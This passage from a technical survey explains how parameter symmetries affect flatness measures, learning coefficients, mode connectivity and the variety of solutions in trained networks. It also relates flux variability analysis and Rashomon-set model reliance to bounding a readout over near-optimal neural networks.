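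One measure of flatness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. In the table above, it rises from 4 to 40,000 while the function stays the same, and Dinh and colleagues proved that rescaling can make it arbitrarily large at any minimum where the Hessian is not zero. Another measure is the highest loss within a small ball around the solution. It grows with the largest eigenvalue, so rescaling can also change it without changing the function. A third is the volume of the connected low-loss region around the solution. Dinh and colleagues proved that this volume is infinite for every minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, provided neither layer's weights are all zero, so by this measure all those minima are equally flat. The band around the hyperbola illustrates why the volume is infinite, since the band gets narrower as a grows but still has infinite area.

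Sharpness does affect training. Plain gradient descent settles at a minimum only if the step size times the largest eigenvalue is below 2. With a step size of 0.2, this product is 0.8 at a = w = √2 and 3.25 at a = 4, w = 0.5. Training can therefore settle at the first pair of weights but will leave the second, though both compute 2x. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) reports something similar in a network trained on handwritten digits. Rescaling the weights partway through training made the measured sharpness spike. The steep slopes then pushed the network away from its zero-error solution, but it soon returned to essentially the same function.

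### Curvature with the symmetries removed

The obvious fix is a flatness measure that rescaling does not change. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) multiplies the curvature by the squared size of the weights. In the two-weight network, the curvature along w is a², so this measure is w²·a², which equals 4 at every optimum.

In *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, Miyagawa (2026) goes further by treating all settings that a symmetry connects as a single point and measuring curvature in the resulting smaller space. For the two-weight network, that space has a single coordinate, p = aw. The loss is ½(p − 2)², and its curvature is 1 regardless of which a and w produced p. With log p as the coordinate, however, the curvature at the optimum would be 4. The curvature no longer depends on which equivalent setting training found, but it still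 depends on how one measures distance between functions, which Miyagawa fixes in advance.

On this basis, Miyagawa then rebuilds the argument that flatness leads to generalisation, for squared error and networks that fit their training data exactly. If a training step does not on average enlarge small deviations from the solution, the corrected curvature, summed over all directions, is at most 2B/η, where B is the number of examples per step and η is the step size. Low curvature limits how much small changes in the training inputs can change the output. If the training data also cover the space of likely inputs well enough, this limits the error on new data. In a test with ten hidden units and 25 examples, all 11 combinations of B and η that met the stability condition satisfied the bound. This checks the calculation but is weak evidence about networks of realistic size, whose training may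 not meet the conditions.

Sharpness measures need a larger correction for language models because of the matrices that cancel inside their attention heads. *A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) cites recent work arguing that a meaningful measure of sharpness for transformers, the networks built from such heads, must remove these symmetries too. Even with a corrected measure, flatter solutions may not always generalise better. In the synthetic tasks of *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025), both sharp and flat solutions generalised perfectly, and the paper proposes treating sharpness as a sign of how complex the learned function is.

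### Where curvature miscounts the freedom

Removing the symmetries works cleanly only at regular points, as Dong and Cheng (2026) call them in *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks*. At a regular point, only small weight changes generated by a symmetry leave the function the same to first order. Points where a unit has dropped out or two units coincide are not regular. Experiments by Şimşek and colleagues showed that networks with spare units do end up at these non-regular points.

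In the earlier network with two hidden units, the solution set consisted of three lines, two of which cross at w₁ = w₂ = 1, a₁ = 2, a₂ = 0. From that point, one can move an amount s of outgoing weight from unit 1 to unit 2, or change w₂ by an amount t. Either change alone leaves the loss the same, so two of the Hessian's four eigenvalues are zero, as they would be if the solutions formed a plane.

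But making both moves together changes the output by

s·[σ((1 + t)x) − σ(x)] ≈ s·t·x·σ′(x)

and the loss rises in proportion to s²t². Only two lines in that plane are solutions. The second derivatives are zero at the crossing, so the Hessian cannot register this.

### The learning coefficient

A better count comes from the volume of low-loss weights around a solution, and specifically from how fast that volume shrinks as the tolerance ε goes to zero. *Singular learning theory*, a branch of statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe for models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions, provides the general law:

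V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

Here c is a constant and m is a whole number called the multiplicity, usually of minor importance. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, proposed the exponent λ, measured around a particular solution, as a gauge of a neural network's complexity. With a single weight w and its solution at w = 0, the cases are:

| loss | weights within the tolerance | λ |
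| --- | --- | --- |
| w² | from −ε^½ to ε^½ | ½ |
| w⁴ | from −ε^¼ to ε^¼ | ¼ |
| independent of w | all | 0 |

If the tolerance becomes 10,000 times smaller, the range of acceptable weights shrinks by a factor of 100 for a loss of w² but only 10 for w⁴. The second derivative at the solution is zero for both w⁴ and a constant loss, so the Hessian does not distinguish them. A network with d weights has λ = d/2 if the loss is quadratic in every direction around the solution. Each direction in which the loss is constant or flatter than quadratic lowers λ.

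In the two-weight network, λ is ½ at every optimum. Going from a = w = √2 to a = 4, w = 0.5 halves the width of the low-loss band, which changes c but not the exponent. More generally, *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) recounts a proof by Lau and colleagues that no smooth, invertible change of coordinates near the solution changes λ. At the crossing in the plane of s and t, λ is ½, whereas curvature alone would give 0. The crossing raises the multiplicity from 1 to 2.

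Exact values of λ are known for a few kinds of network. For a linear network with d inputs, r < d hidden units and d outputs, *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) gives λ = ½·r(2d − r). With d = 100 and r = 10, the network has 2,000 weights. The invertible 10 × 10 matrices that cancel between the layers account for 100 free directions, so the other 1,900 are constrained and λ is 950. The calculation is much harder with non-linear units. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives upper bounds on λ for networks with one hidden layer and smooth activation functions.

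In the Bayesian account that *Patterning* (2026) uses, λ determines which of several algorithms with equal loss is most probable once there is enough data. Suppose two solutions have λ = 10 and λ = 12 and similar constants. At ε = 0.01, the first has about 10,000 times as much low-loss volume around it. Gradient descent does not pick weights at random from this volume, so it won't necessarily find the first solution more often.

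### Estimates in trained networks

Nobody has a formula for λ in a large language model, so researchers estimate it by sampling. They add noise to the training procedure, along with a force that pulls the weights back toward their trained values, and measure the average rise in loss. At noise temperature T, a direction in which the loss grows as w² adds T/2 to the average loss, and one in which it grows as w⁴ adds T/4. Dividing the total rise by T therefore gives an estimate of λ.

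Urdshals and colleagues estimated λ this way for Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights, at many points in training, and compared it with how far each model could be compressed. They rounded every weight to one of a limited number of levels and found the fewest levels that kept the loss from rising by more than 0.5. Over long stretches of training, this minimum rose almost linearly with the estimated λ (R² of at least 0.98). This suggests that the estimates reflect a real property of the models, although the theory predicts a straight line for the logarithm of the number of levels. The tolerance was also loose, since a rise of 0.5 cuts the typical probability of the correct next word by about 40%. Urdshals and colleagues caution that the estimates are sensitive to the sampler's settings and probably differ from the true values.

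Ji and colleagues found a more basic difficulty in Pythia-1B. Under standard settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so it was no longer sampling near the solution. When the sampler was restrained strongly enough to preserve the predictions, the estimate reflected only the restraint. When they instead confined the samples to a region where the predictions stayed nearly the same, the loss was almost perfectly quadratic, and departures from that shape changed the estimate by about 0.03%. Within that region, the estimate amounts to the count of sharp directions described above, which depends on the threshold. These measurements cover one model and one artificial task, but they give reason to doubt that published values of λ for language models count the free directions immediately around the solution.

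Instead of estimating the exponent, one can estimate the volume at a fixed tolerance. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) does this from a small number of samples, and can define the region by how much the network's predictions change. This approach is closer to the definition of the solution set used here, which has a positive tolerance.

### Paths between separately trained networks

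All these measurements describe the region around a single solution. Two training runs that start from different random weights usually end far apart. Their solutions are *mode connected* if a path of low-loss weights joins them. Zhao and colleagues trace this research to 2018, when Garipov, Draxler and others found curved low-loss paths between separately trained networks.

Straight paths are a stricter test, and even networks that compute exactly the same function can fail it. The settings (4, 0.5) and (0.5, 4) both compute 2x, but halfway between them a = w = 2.25, so the product is about 5.06 and the loss is about 4.7. The hyperbola aw = 2 joins the same two points at zero loss.

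Reordering causes the same problem in larger networks. If unit 5 detects horizontal edges in one network and vertical edges in the other, the average of the two may detect neither. Researchers therefore align the networks first, reordering the units of one to match the most similar units in the other. Lim and colleagues discuss a conjecture by Entezari and co-workers that straight low-loss paths generally exist after accounting for every reordering.

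Attention heads would need more than reordering before being averaged. Flipping the signs of all of a head's query and key weights leaves its scores unchanged. But averaging the original head with the flipped one makes every query and key zero, so the averaged head attends equally to all words.

Lim and colleagues tested the role of symmetry by comparing ordinary networks with two designs that have fewer symmetries. One was the design with fixed random weights described earlier. The other used an activation function that mixes the units through a fixed random matrix, which provably removes both the reordering and the rescaling symmetries of the activation function. They measured the *barrier*, meaning how far the test loss at the midpoint of the straight path exceeds the average loss of its two ends:

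| | ordinary | ordinary, aligned | mixing activation | fixed weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| image classifier (ResNet) | 3.29 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 0.93 |
| the same, eight times as wide | 2.64 | 0.51 | 1.49 | 0.03 |
| graph network, citation data | 1.48 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The midpoint between two ordinary image classifiers did worse than uniform guessing, which gives a loss of 2.3 on this ten-class task. Fixing some of the weights nearly eliminated the barrier in the wide network and did better than alignment in every row. Alignment may have fallen short because the search missed the best reordering, or because other symmetries matter too.

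However, symmetry is probably not the whole explanation. The mixing activation has the stronger proof, but its barriers were much larger. The two networks in each fixed-weight pair also shared their fixed weights, which were large compared with the trained ones. Besides removing symmetries, these shared weights may have steered both runs towards a similar arrangement of units.

Holding some weights fixed did not make training converge on a single solution. Lim and colleagues report that the trained weights of their modified networks were often about as far apart as those of ordinary networks. In the wide image classifier, the midpoint between two such distant solutions had almost the same loss as the solutions. The remaining freedom in that network's solutions is continuous, and reordering does not account for it. As far as anyone can tell, rescaling does not either.

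## Do equally good networks compute in different ways?

Two equally good networks may be the same network with its units reordered or its weights rescaled. To show that they compute differently, researchers need a difference that no parameter symmetry could produce. It is enough to find an input to which the networks respond differently, or a difference in an internal measurement that reordering, sign flips and rescaling leave unchanged.

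### Equal test scores, different behaviour elsewhere

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. They ran stress tests, which use inputs that deliberately differ from the training data, and found that models with equal held-out accuracy could behave differently on these inputs. Their cases included image recognition, medical imaging and language processing.

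One of their examples is an epidemic model with two parameters. Suppose each infected person infects β others per day at first and stays infectious for D days on average. While almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of cases grows at a rate of β − 1/D per day. The pairs β = 0.5, D = 4 and β = 0.35, D = 10 both give 0.25, so one cannot distinguish them from early case counts. But under the standard equations, 15% of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic and 36% at the peak of the second.

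The pairs that fit the early data form one continuous curve, and the epidemic changes gradually along it. In recurrent networks, units feed back on one another, so their activity evolves over time. Later work on these networks found equally good solutions that differ qualitatively.

### Different ways to keep time

In *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021) first trained 10,000 networks, each with two units and four weights, from random starting weights. Each network's activity had to move from (1, 0) to (0, 1) by time 10, and the loss depended only on the activity at that time. In some networks, the activity settled near the target. In others, it kept circling past the target, or passed through it once and then decayed to zero.

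A linear version with two time steps shows how the solution set can split into separate pieces. Suppose the first step takes the activity from (1, 0) to (p, q). If q is zero, that step only scales the starting state, and the second step scales it again, so the activity never reaches (0, 1). For every other (p, q), exactly one set of weights completes the task. The solution set is therefore a plane with a line removed, and no continuous path of solutions leads from positive q to negative q. In the non-linear network, Turner and colleagues also found different kinds of solutions on one continuous surface of low loss, so a low-loss path between two networks does not guarantee that they work alike.

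They then trained 400 networks on each of three tasks from neuroscience. The networks had 20 to 50 tanh units and otherwise used the same settings.

| task | what the network must do | most common types of solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| interval reproduction | repeat the interval between two pulses | 4 types cover 93% of networks |
| delayed discrimination | compare the heights of two pulses | 8 types cover 69% |
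| interval discrimination | compare the lengths of two intervals | 4 types cover 88% |

In interval reproduction, a network receives two pulses, Ready and Set, between 20 and 50 time steps apart, and must produce a Go pulse the same interval after Set. Two networks did well on the training intervals but timed them differently. One went through different patterns of activity during the two waits. The other used a single countdown for both. Ready started the countdown at about 50 steps, so after an interval of 40 steps it would stand at about 10, and Set would have to move it back to 40. When Set came later than in training, the first network's activity settled into a repeating loop, while the second network's countdown ran out and it produced Go before Set had arrived.

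In delayed discrimination, a network must remember the height of the first pulse for up to 24 steps. Some networks stored the height as a nearly constant pattern of activity and others as an oscillation. When the pulses were higher and the delays longer than in training, the oscillation could also appear in the output.

Turner and colleagues wrote a program to sort the networks into types. It runs each network well beyond the normal length of a trial, merges stretches of activity that converge, and reduces the result to a small diagram of states and transitions. Networks with the same diagram count as one type. The numbers in the table therefore depend on the program's settings, since a stricter criterion for merging would generally preserve more detail. The diagrams omit how long each transition takes.

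A classifier could partly predict a network's type from its activity on familiar inputs. On the interval reproduction task, it confused two types that behave alike on the training intervals and differ only after the Go pulse. An experimenter who recorded activity only during the trained task would also have difficulty telling these types apart.

The design of the network also affects which solutions appear. One type of solution appeared in none of the 400 plain networks but was the most common among gated recurrent units (GRUs), a design in which each unit can control how fast its activity changes. Researchers can also look for solutions that ordinary training rarely finds by training a network to differ from a reference network.

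Some tasks allow less variety. Turner and colleagues also trained networks to add up whichever of two input streams a context signal selected. These networks all solved the task with the same kind of dynamics and differed only in degree. A 2019 study by Maheswaranathan and colleagues similarly found largely universal dynamics across thousands of trained recurrent networks. Turner and colleagues suspect that the tasks in that study leave less freedom because they require an informative output at every moment, whereas their own three require one only at the end of a trial. They did not test this idea, but a later study of 3,400 recurrent networks examined how task difficulty affects the variety of solutions.

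### Two ways to remove a rhythm

Unfamiliar inputs exposed the differences between Turner's networks. The 20 rhythm-switching networks of Yamaguti and Nakamura differ visibly during the task they were trained on, but only in recordings of single neurons. When a cue requires a switch from alpha (8–13 Hz) to beta (14–29 Hz), the alpha oscillation has to disappear from the neurons' average activity, but individual neurons can continue to oscillate at alpha frequencies.

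In 7 of the 20 networks, the neurons' own alpha oscillations shrank to a tenth or less of their former size. In the other 13, the neurons kept oscillating at alpha frequencies but out of step with one another, so their oscillations cancelled in the average. In one of these 13 networks, 98 of the 100 neurons kept more than half of their alpha amplitude, and the amplitude nearly doubled on average, yet almost no alpha remained in the output.

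Yamaguti and Nakamura showed this by dividing each neuron's alpha amplitude in the beta state by its amplitude in the alpha state, then averaging the ratio over all neurons. The averages for the 20 networks formed two clusters. Reordering the neurons or flipping their signs does not change this average, so networks from different clusters are not relabelled copies of each other.

Another measure varied much less between networks. Each neuron had a time constant, also set by training, that determined how slowly it reacted. In gamma (30–50 Hz), the fastest rhythm, quick neurons had the largest oscillations. The rank correlation between time constant and amplitude averaged −0.82 across the networks, with a standard deviation of only 0.06. By contrast, the correlation between the neurons' amplitudes in beta and in gamma ranged from 0.46 to 0.92. Theta, the slowest rhythm, involved a largely separate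 population of neurons, but even this population overlapped somewhat more with the beta population in a few networks.

Holding the fastest 10% of neurons at their average activity removed essentially all beta and gamma power in the median network, while doing the same to the slowest 10% left 96% of the gamma power. The link between time constant and amplitude also grew stronger with frequency in 19 more networks that began training with different time constants. Yamaguti and Nakamura argue that a fast rhythm requires neurons that can react quickly, and that connections between slow neurons cannot fully compensate for their absence. If so, the readout is stable because every solution has to meet this constraint, whereas the loss does not determine how a network removes alpha.

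### The clock and the pizza

The best-known dispute over whether networks learn different algorithms concerns modular addition, in which a network must find the remainder when a + b is divided by a fixed number n. With n = 12 this is clock arithmetic, where 10 + 3 gives 1. Small networks often learn to represent the numbers as points on a circle, with a at angle wa, where w = 2πk/n. The whole number k is the circle's *frequency*, and a network usually uses several circles with different frequencies.

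In 2023, Nanda and co-workers concluded that a small transformer adds the two angles, much as one does on a clock face. Adding angles requires multiplying coordinates, since cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and attention can do the multiplication. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this procedure the clock and described a second one, the pizza, in networks with constant attention. These networks average the two points on the circle, which gives

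cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

On a 12-hour dial, the pairs 1 and 3, 0 and 4, and 8 and 8 all sum to 4. Their midpoints all lie on the line through 2, the centre and 8, so this line identifies the sum. The hidden units then double the midpoint's angle. Absolute values are enough for this step, and ReLUs can compute them because |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). The method has trouble with opposite points. For example, 1 and 7 have a different sum from 2 and 8, but both pairs have their midpoint at the centre. Using several circles together reduces this problem.

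The two procedures give each candidate answer c a different score:

| procedure | score for c, from one circle |
| --- | --- |
| clock | cos(w(a + b − c)) |
| pizza | \|cos(w(a − b)/2)\| · cos(w(a + b − c)) |

Using n = 59, Zhong and colleagues took a network with constant attention and removed all but one circle from its representation of the numbers. The pizza formula then explained 99% of the variation in its scores, and the clock formula about 75%. With three circles, this network answered 91% of the sums correctly, while a network with learned attention answered them all correctly. They also trained one-layer transformers that blended constant and learned attention in varying proportions. Transformers with more learned attention tended to use the clock, and wider ones needed more learned attention before they did so.

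The choice between clock and pizza therefore depended heavily on the design of the network, so this result is weaker evidence than Turner's that a single design has several solutions. The labels also covered only a minority of networks. Only 34% of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left the detailed analysis of those algorithms to future work. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless cites their study, among others, when it describes the circle as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition.

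### One algorithm or several?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are versions of one algorithm. They compare this algorithm to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us find a number below 91 from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

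According to McCracken and colleagues, networks do something similar, but approximately. The units of one frequency narrow the answer to numbers that lie close together on that frequency's circle. Neighbours on one circle are usually far apart on another, so a handful of frequencies can single out the answer. To test this, the researchers trained transformers and plain feedforward networks with one to four layers, then replaced the input to each hidden unit with fitted sine waves. Across a wide range of settings, this did not reduce accuracy.

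They accept that the clock and the pizza differ in detail, as two programs can carry out the same search with different data structures. However, the two share an algorithm partly by definition. By their own account, any unit that responds as a sine wave meets their condition for picking out a group of neighbouring numbers. The experiments mainly show that the units are close to sinusoidal, and much of the common algorithm follows from that.

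Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make the stronger claim that the clock does not arise in practice. They model the input to a first-layer unit as

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

where φ and ψ are fixed angles, or phases, that belong to the unit. If φ = ψ in every unit, the inputs to all units of one frequency depend only on the sum of the two points on the circle. They then form a disc, as in the pizza. If the phases are unrelated, the inputs preserve both points separately and form a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

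They studied 703 networks with one hidden layer, either in total across four designs (according to the main text) or for each design (according to the appendix). A unit with equal phases responds most strongly when a and b are equal or nearly equal. They found this pattern in networks with constant attention, networks with learned attention, and networks that add the representations of the two numbers. Networks that receive the two representations side by side formed a torus instead. A clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published also had the disc, with two dimensions capturing more than 99% of the variation among the units of one frequency.

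This result does not overturn the earlier measurements, because the two groups measured different quantities. Zhong and colleagues classified networks by their output scores and the gradients of those scores, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues mainly used the inputs to the hidden units. Two networks can both have a disc in their hidden-unit inputs while their output scores depend on a − b to different degrees. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also treat the disc and the torus as one family, since adding coordinates in pairs turns the torus into the disc, but this addition loses the order of the two input numbers, which the torus preserves.

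The number of solutions therefore depends on the level of description. For n = 59 there are 29 distinct frequencies, and the count runs from one to many thousands:

| level of description | possible solutions |
| --- | --- |
| overall strategy | one, if the units are sinusoidal |
| shape of the inputs to the first hidden layer | disc or torus |
| choice of frequencies, if a network uses five | 118,755 |

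Knowing a network's strategy, shape and frequencies does not fully explain how it works. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues ran the hidden layer on every possible input to confirm that it doubles the angle. This showed what the layer computes, but not how its units compute it.

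## How is the range of a readout over all optima computed?

Training many networks reveals the solutions that a training procedure tends to find, so it can understate how much a readout varies. A *variability analysis* searches directly for the smallest and largest values the readout can take while the objective stays good enough. Biologists can do this exactly for models of metabolism. For neural networks, the same problem is easy to state but usually too hard to solve exactly.

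### Flux variability analysis

Mahadevan and Schilling (2003), in *The effects of alternate optimal solutions in constraint-based genome-scale metabolic models*, computed how far the fluxes can vary among the optimal solutions of a flux balance model of *E. coli*. Biologists now call the method flux variability analysis. Budinich, Bourdon and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-objective constraint-based approach for modeling genome-scale microbial ecosystems*, give its standard form:

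1. Maximise the objective c·v subject to Sv = 0 and l ≤ v ≤ u. Call the maximum z*.
2. Choose a fraction α between 0 and 1, and add the requirement c·v ≥ αz*.
3. For each reaction j, find the smallest and then the largest vⱼ that meets all these requirements.

The vector v lists the fluxes, l and u are their lower and upper limits, and c gives the weight of each flux in the objective. The balance equations of flux balance analysis, one per chemical, are written Sv = 0, where the table S holds their coefficients. A model with 1,000 reactions needs 2,001 optimisations, one to find z* and two for each reaction.

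Suppose two parallel routes make the same product. Each can carry up to 8 units, and the cell can use at most 10 units of the product, so the maximum is 10. To reach it, each route must carry at least 2, because the other cannot carry more than 8. Requiring less than the full optimum widens the ranges:

| required share of the optimum | route 1 | route 2 | total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 2 to 8 | 2 to 8 | 10 |
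| 90% | 1 to 8 | 1 to 8 | 9 to 10 |
| 80% | 0 to 8 | 0 to 8 | 8 to 10 |

Budinich and colleagues call a reaction essential if its range excludes zero. At the full optimum, both routes are essential in this sense, although neither flux is identifiable. *Genome-Scale Metabolic Modeling for Unraveling Molecular Mechanisms of High Threat Pathogens* (Sertbas and Ulgen, 2020) instead uses the word for reactions whose minimum and maximum are equal and nonzero, a stricter condition that only the total meets.

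Rowe, Palsson and King (2018), in *Escher-FBA*, give a realistic example that anyone can repeat in a web browser. Their small model of *E. coli* has a maximum growth rate of 0.874 per hour. When they held growth at 0.870, or 99.5% of the maximum, the flux through a step in glycolysis, the main pathway for breaking down sugar, ranged from 15.44 to 16.68 millimoles per gram of dry cells per hour. The flux through a step in the glyoxylate shunt, a side route, ranged from 0 to 2.64. Fast growth therefore nearly fixes the glycolytic flux but doesn't determine whether the shunt runs, so a modeller who found the shunt on or off in a single solution could not attribute that to fast growth.

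Sometimes one end of the range is enough. Rowe and colleagues also compared two engineered strains that make the chemical 1-propanol. They held production at 99% of its maximum and minimised the flux through the first step of another sugar pathway, the pentose phosphate pathway. The minimum was zero in one strain but substantial in the other, so only the second strain needs the pathway to produce that much.

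An arbitrary choice among optima can also affect later calculations. Mahadevan and Schilling examined methods that predict a mutant's fluxes by keeping them as close as possible to the normal cell's. If the normal cell has several optimal sets of fluxes, the prediction can depend on which one the modeller starts from. Other readouts are more robust. *Conservation of high-flux backbone in alternate optimal and near-optimal flux distributions* (2009) reports that a backbone of high-flux reactions persists across the alternative sets of fluxes.

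The limits on the fluxes are also assumptions, and they can produce the result. Moon, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling tissue-specific Drosophila metabolism identifies high sugar diet-induced metabolic dysregulation in muscle*, modelled fruit-fly muscle on a high-sugar diet. They constrained glucose uptake and several reactions, including one in glycolysis, to match earlier findings in diabetic muscle. Variability analysis combined with sampling then gave lower flux through these reactions, as the constraints implied. The independent evidence for slower glycolysis came from tracing labelled carbon in live flies.

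### The same calculation for a neural network

In a neural network, the loss takes the place of growth and a readout r takes the place of a flux:

minimise r(θ), then maximise r(θ), subject to L(θ) ≤ L* + ε

Nobody knows the lowest achievable loss L_min of a large network, so L* is usually the lowest loss found so far. L* cannot be below L_min, so the constraint admits every member of the solution set S(ε) and possibly some networks with slightly higher loss.

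In the two-weight network, where the loss is zero when aw = 2, w has no minimum or maximum until we limit the size of the weights, much as metabolic models limit every flux. Suppose the limit is a² + w² ≤ 5. Substituting a = 2/w gives

w⁴ − 5w² + 4 ≤ 0, or (w² − 1)(w² − 4) ≤ 0

On the positive branch, w therefore ranges from 1 to 2, while aw stays at 2. The range of w depends on the limit. With a² + w² ≤ 10, w would range from about 0.65 to 3.10, and with a² + w² ≤ 4 it could only be √2, but aw would still be 2 in both cases.

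On the negative branch, w ranges from −2 to −1. Reporting only the overall minimum and maximum, −2 and 2, would wrongly suggest that w could be 0.5. Flux ranges have no such gaps, because a mixture of two optimal sets of fluxes is also optimal.

In any ReLU network, the range of a single weight also mostly reflects the size limit, because of the rescaling symmetry. The calculation is more informative for readouts that the known symmetries don't change.

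### How much do good models rely on a variable?

Statisticians reached the same formulation through a different readout. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) measured how much a model's predictions depend on one input variable. They scrambled the variable across the data, so that it carried no information about the outcome, and divided the new loss by the original one. This ratio, called *model reliance*, is 1 if scrambling makes no difference and 2 if it doubles the loss.

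*Model class reliance* is the range of this ratio over all models in a chosen class whose loss is at most ε above that of a reference model. Fisher and colleagues call this set of models a *Rashomon set*, after the 1950 film in which four witnesses describe the same event differently. It is essentially a solution set with the reference model's loss in place of L*. Every model in the set relies heavily on the variable if the lower end of the range is high, and none relies on it much if the upper end is close to 1.

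They applied the method to COMPAS, a proprietary score of the risk that a defendant will reoffend, to find out how much it depends on race and sex. They could not inspect COMPAS, so they studied models that predict its scores from the public records of 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida. They set the tolerance at a tenth of the loss estimated by cross-validation, which tests models on data left out of training.

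| variables | reliance of the reference model | range over good models | 95% interval for the range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
| age, number of priors, felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

Among the good models, reliance on race and sex is at most 1.56, below the minimum of 1.77 for the other variables. The intervals for sampling error overlap slightly, so this separation is less certain than the ranges suggest. The reference model's value of 1.09 alone would not have shown how much another good model might rely on race and sex.

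The conclusion about COMPAS also assumes that the class contains a good model that relies on these variables as much as COMPAS does. This may not hold, because the class restricted the size of the models' coefficients, and as a result no model in it, good or bad, had a reliance above the upper end of 3.61. Like the limit on a² + w², this restriction may have determined the end of the range, and COMPAS itself could rely more on age and criminal history.

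### Exact ranges, outer bounds and inner bounds

Flux variability analysis is exact because each step is a *linear program*, an optimisation in which the objective and all the constraints are linear. The permitted fluxes form a convex set, which means the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A search that cannot improve its result by small steps has therefore reached the true extreme. We can also prove from the constraints that no more extreme value is possible. In the example with two routes, the total is 10 and route 2 carries at most 8, so route 1 carries at least 2.

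Another exact method is to list every good model. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) does this for decision trees, which predict by applying a short series of tests to the input, and then takes the smallest and largest reliance from the list. According to Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, this requires immense memory and computing time even for such simple models. Their faster approximation regularly recovers almost all of the set, but that may not be enough to find the range, since the few missing trees could be the ones with the smallest or largest reliance. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) contrasts listing the models with finding the extremes directly, as flux variability analysis does.

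Fisher and colleagues also avoid listing the models. They derive an *outer bound*, an interval certain to contain the whole range. Suppose they can prove that the original loss and the scrambled loss add up to at least 3 for every model in the class. Any model with an original loss of at most 1 must have a scrambled loss of at least 2, and so a reliance of at least 2. The bound holds even if no model attains it. The proof depends on knowing the true minimum of the sum, which they could compute for linear models and for models that predict from similarity to stored examples. They described the calculation for neural networks as an open problem.

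The loss of a deep network is not convex, so a search can stop at a point that no small step improves, even when a more extreme solution exists elsewhere. The values it finds form an *inner bound* on the range. Each comes from a network within the tolerance, so the true range is at least as wide as their span, but it may be much wider.

As a result, it is much easier to prove that a readout varies than that it is fixed. Two solutions within the loss tolerance prove that it varies if they give different values. In the two-weight network, swapping the starting weights moved the final w from 1 to 2. But suppose a researcher starts from w = 1 and looks for a solution with negative w by taking small steps within the solution set. Every path to the negative branch crosses aw = 0, where the loss is 2, so with a small tolerance the search must fail. The researcher might conclude that the sign of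 w is identifiable, although half of the solutions have the opposite sign. A failed search is stronger evidence if the same procedure can find alternatives already known to exist, such as a sign-flipped copy of the network.

### Rashomon sets of neural networks

Most work on neural networks computes only inner bounds on the range. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) says that finding every member of the Rashomon set is computationally infeasible, and that the usual substitute is retraining from different random starting weights.

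The number of good networks that such retraining finds is a poor guide to how much they differ. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks on tabular data and on images. In each pool they varied the starting weights, the order of the training data, the random switching-off of units during training, or all three. Varying only the starting weights often left fewer networks within the tolerance than varying either of the other two, but the predictions of those networks differed more. On the tabular data, the set of important input features also generally varied most among networks with different starting weights. A researcher who varied only the order of the data could therefore find many good networks and still underestimate the range.

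An alternative is to solve part of the problem nearly exactly. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, studied image classifiers that compare parts of an image with learned examples, or *prototypes*, and then combine the similarity scores in a final layer. They froze everything except the final layer, which makes the loss convex. Near the optimum w*, they approximated the loss by its curvature, so that the good settings w satisfy

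½ (w − w*)ᵀH(w − w*) ≤ ε

where H is the Hessian for the final layer and ε is the allowed rise in loss. This region is an ellipsoid, and the range of any one weight has a simple formula:

wⱼ* ± √(2ε·(H⁻¹)ⱼⱼ)

If each prototype has a single weight, the approximation implies that the classifier can do without prototype j when this range includes zero. Donnelly and colleagues use the ellipsoid to check this and to adjust the remaining weights. They tested the method on three image collections with six network designs each. Computing the set for a trained network took less than 20 minutes in all 18 cases. When they then removed up to 100 randomly chosen prototypes, accuracy on test images stayed about the same.

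Freezing the earlier layers can only shrink the set of good models. A prototype that seems necessary in the frozen network might be removable if the other layers could change, so the method can show that a prototype is removable but not that the task requires it. Donnelly and colleagues enlarge the set by adding new prototypes when no good model meets a user's demands. The curvature formula is also approximate, so a claim about a particular model requires checking that model's actual loss.

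### Choosing the tolerance

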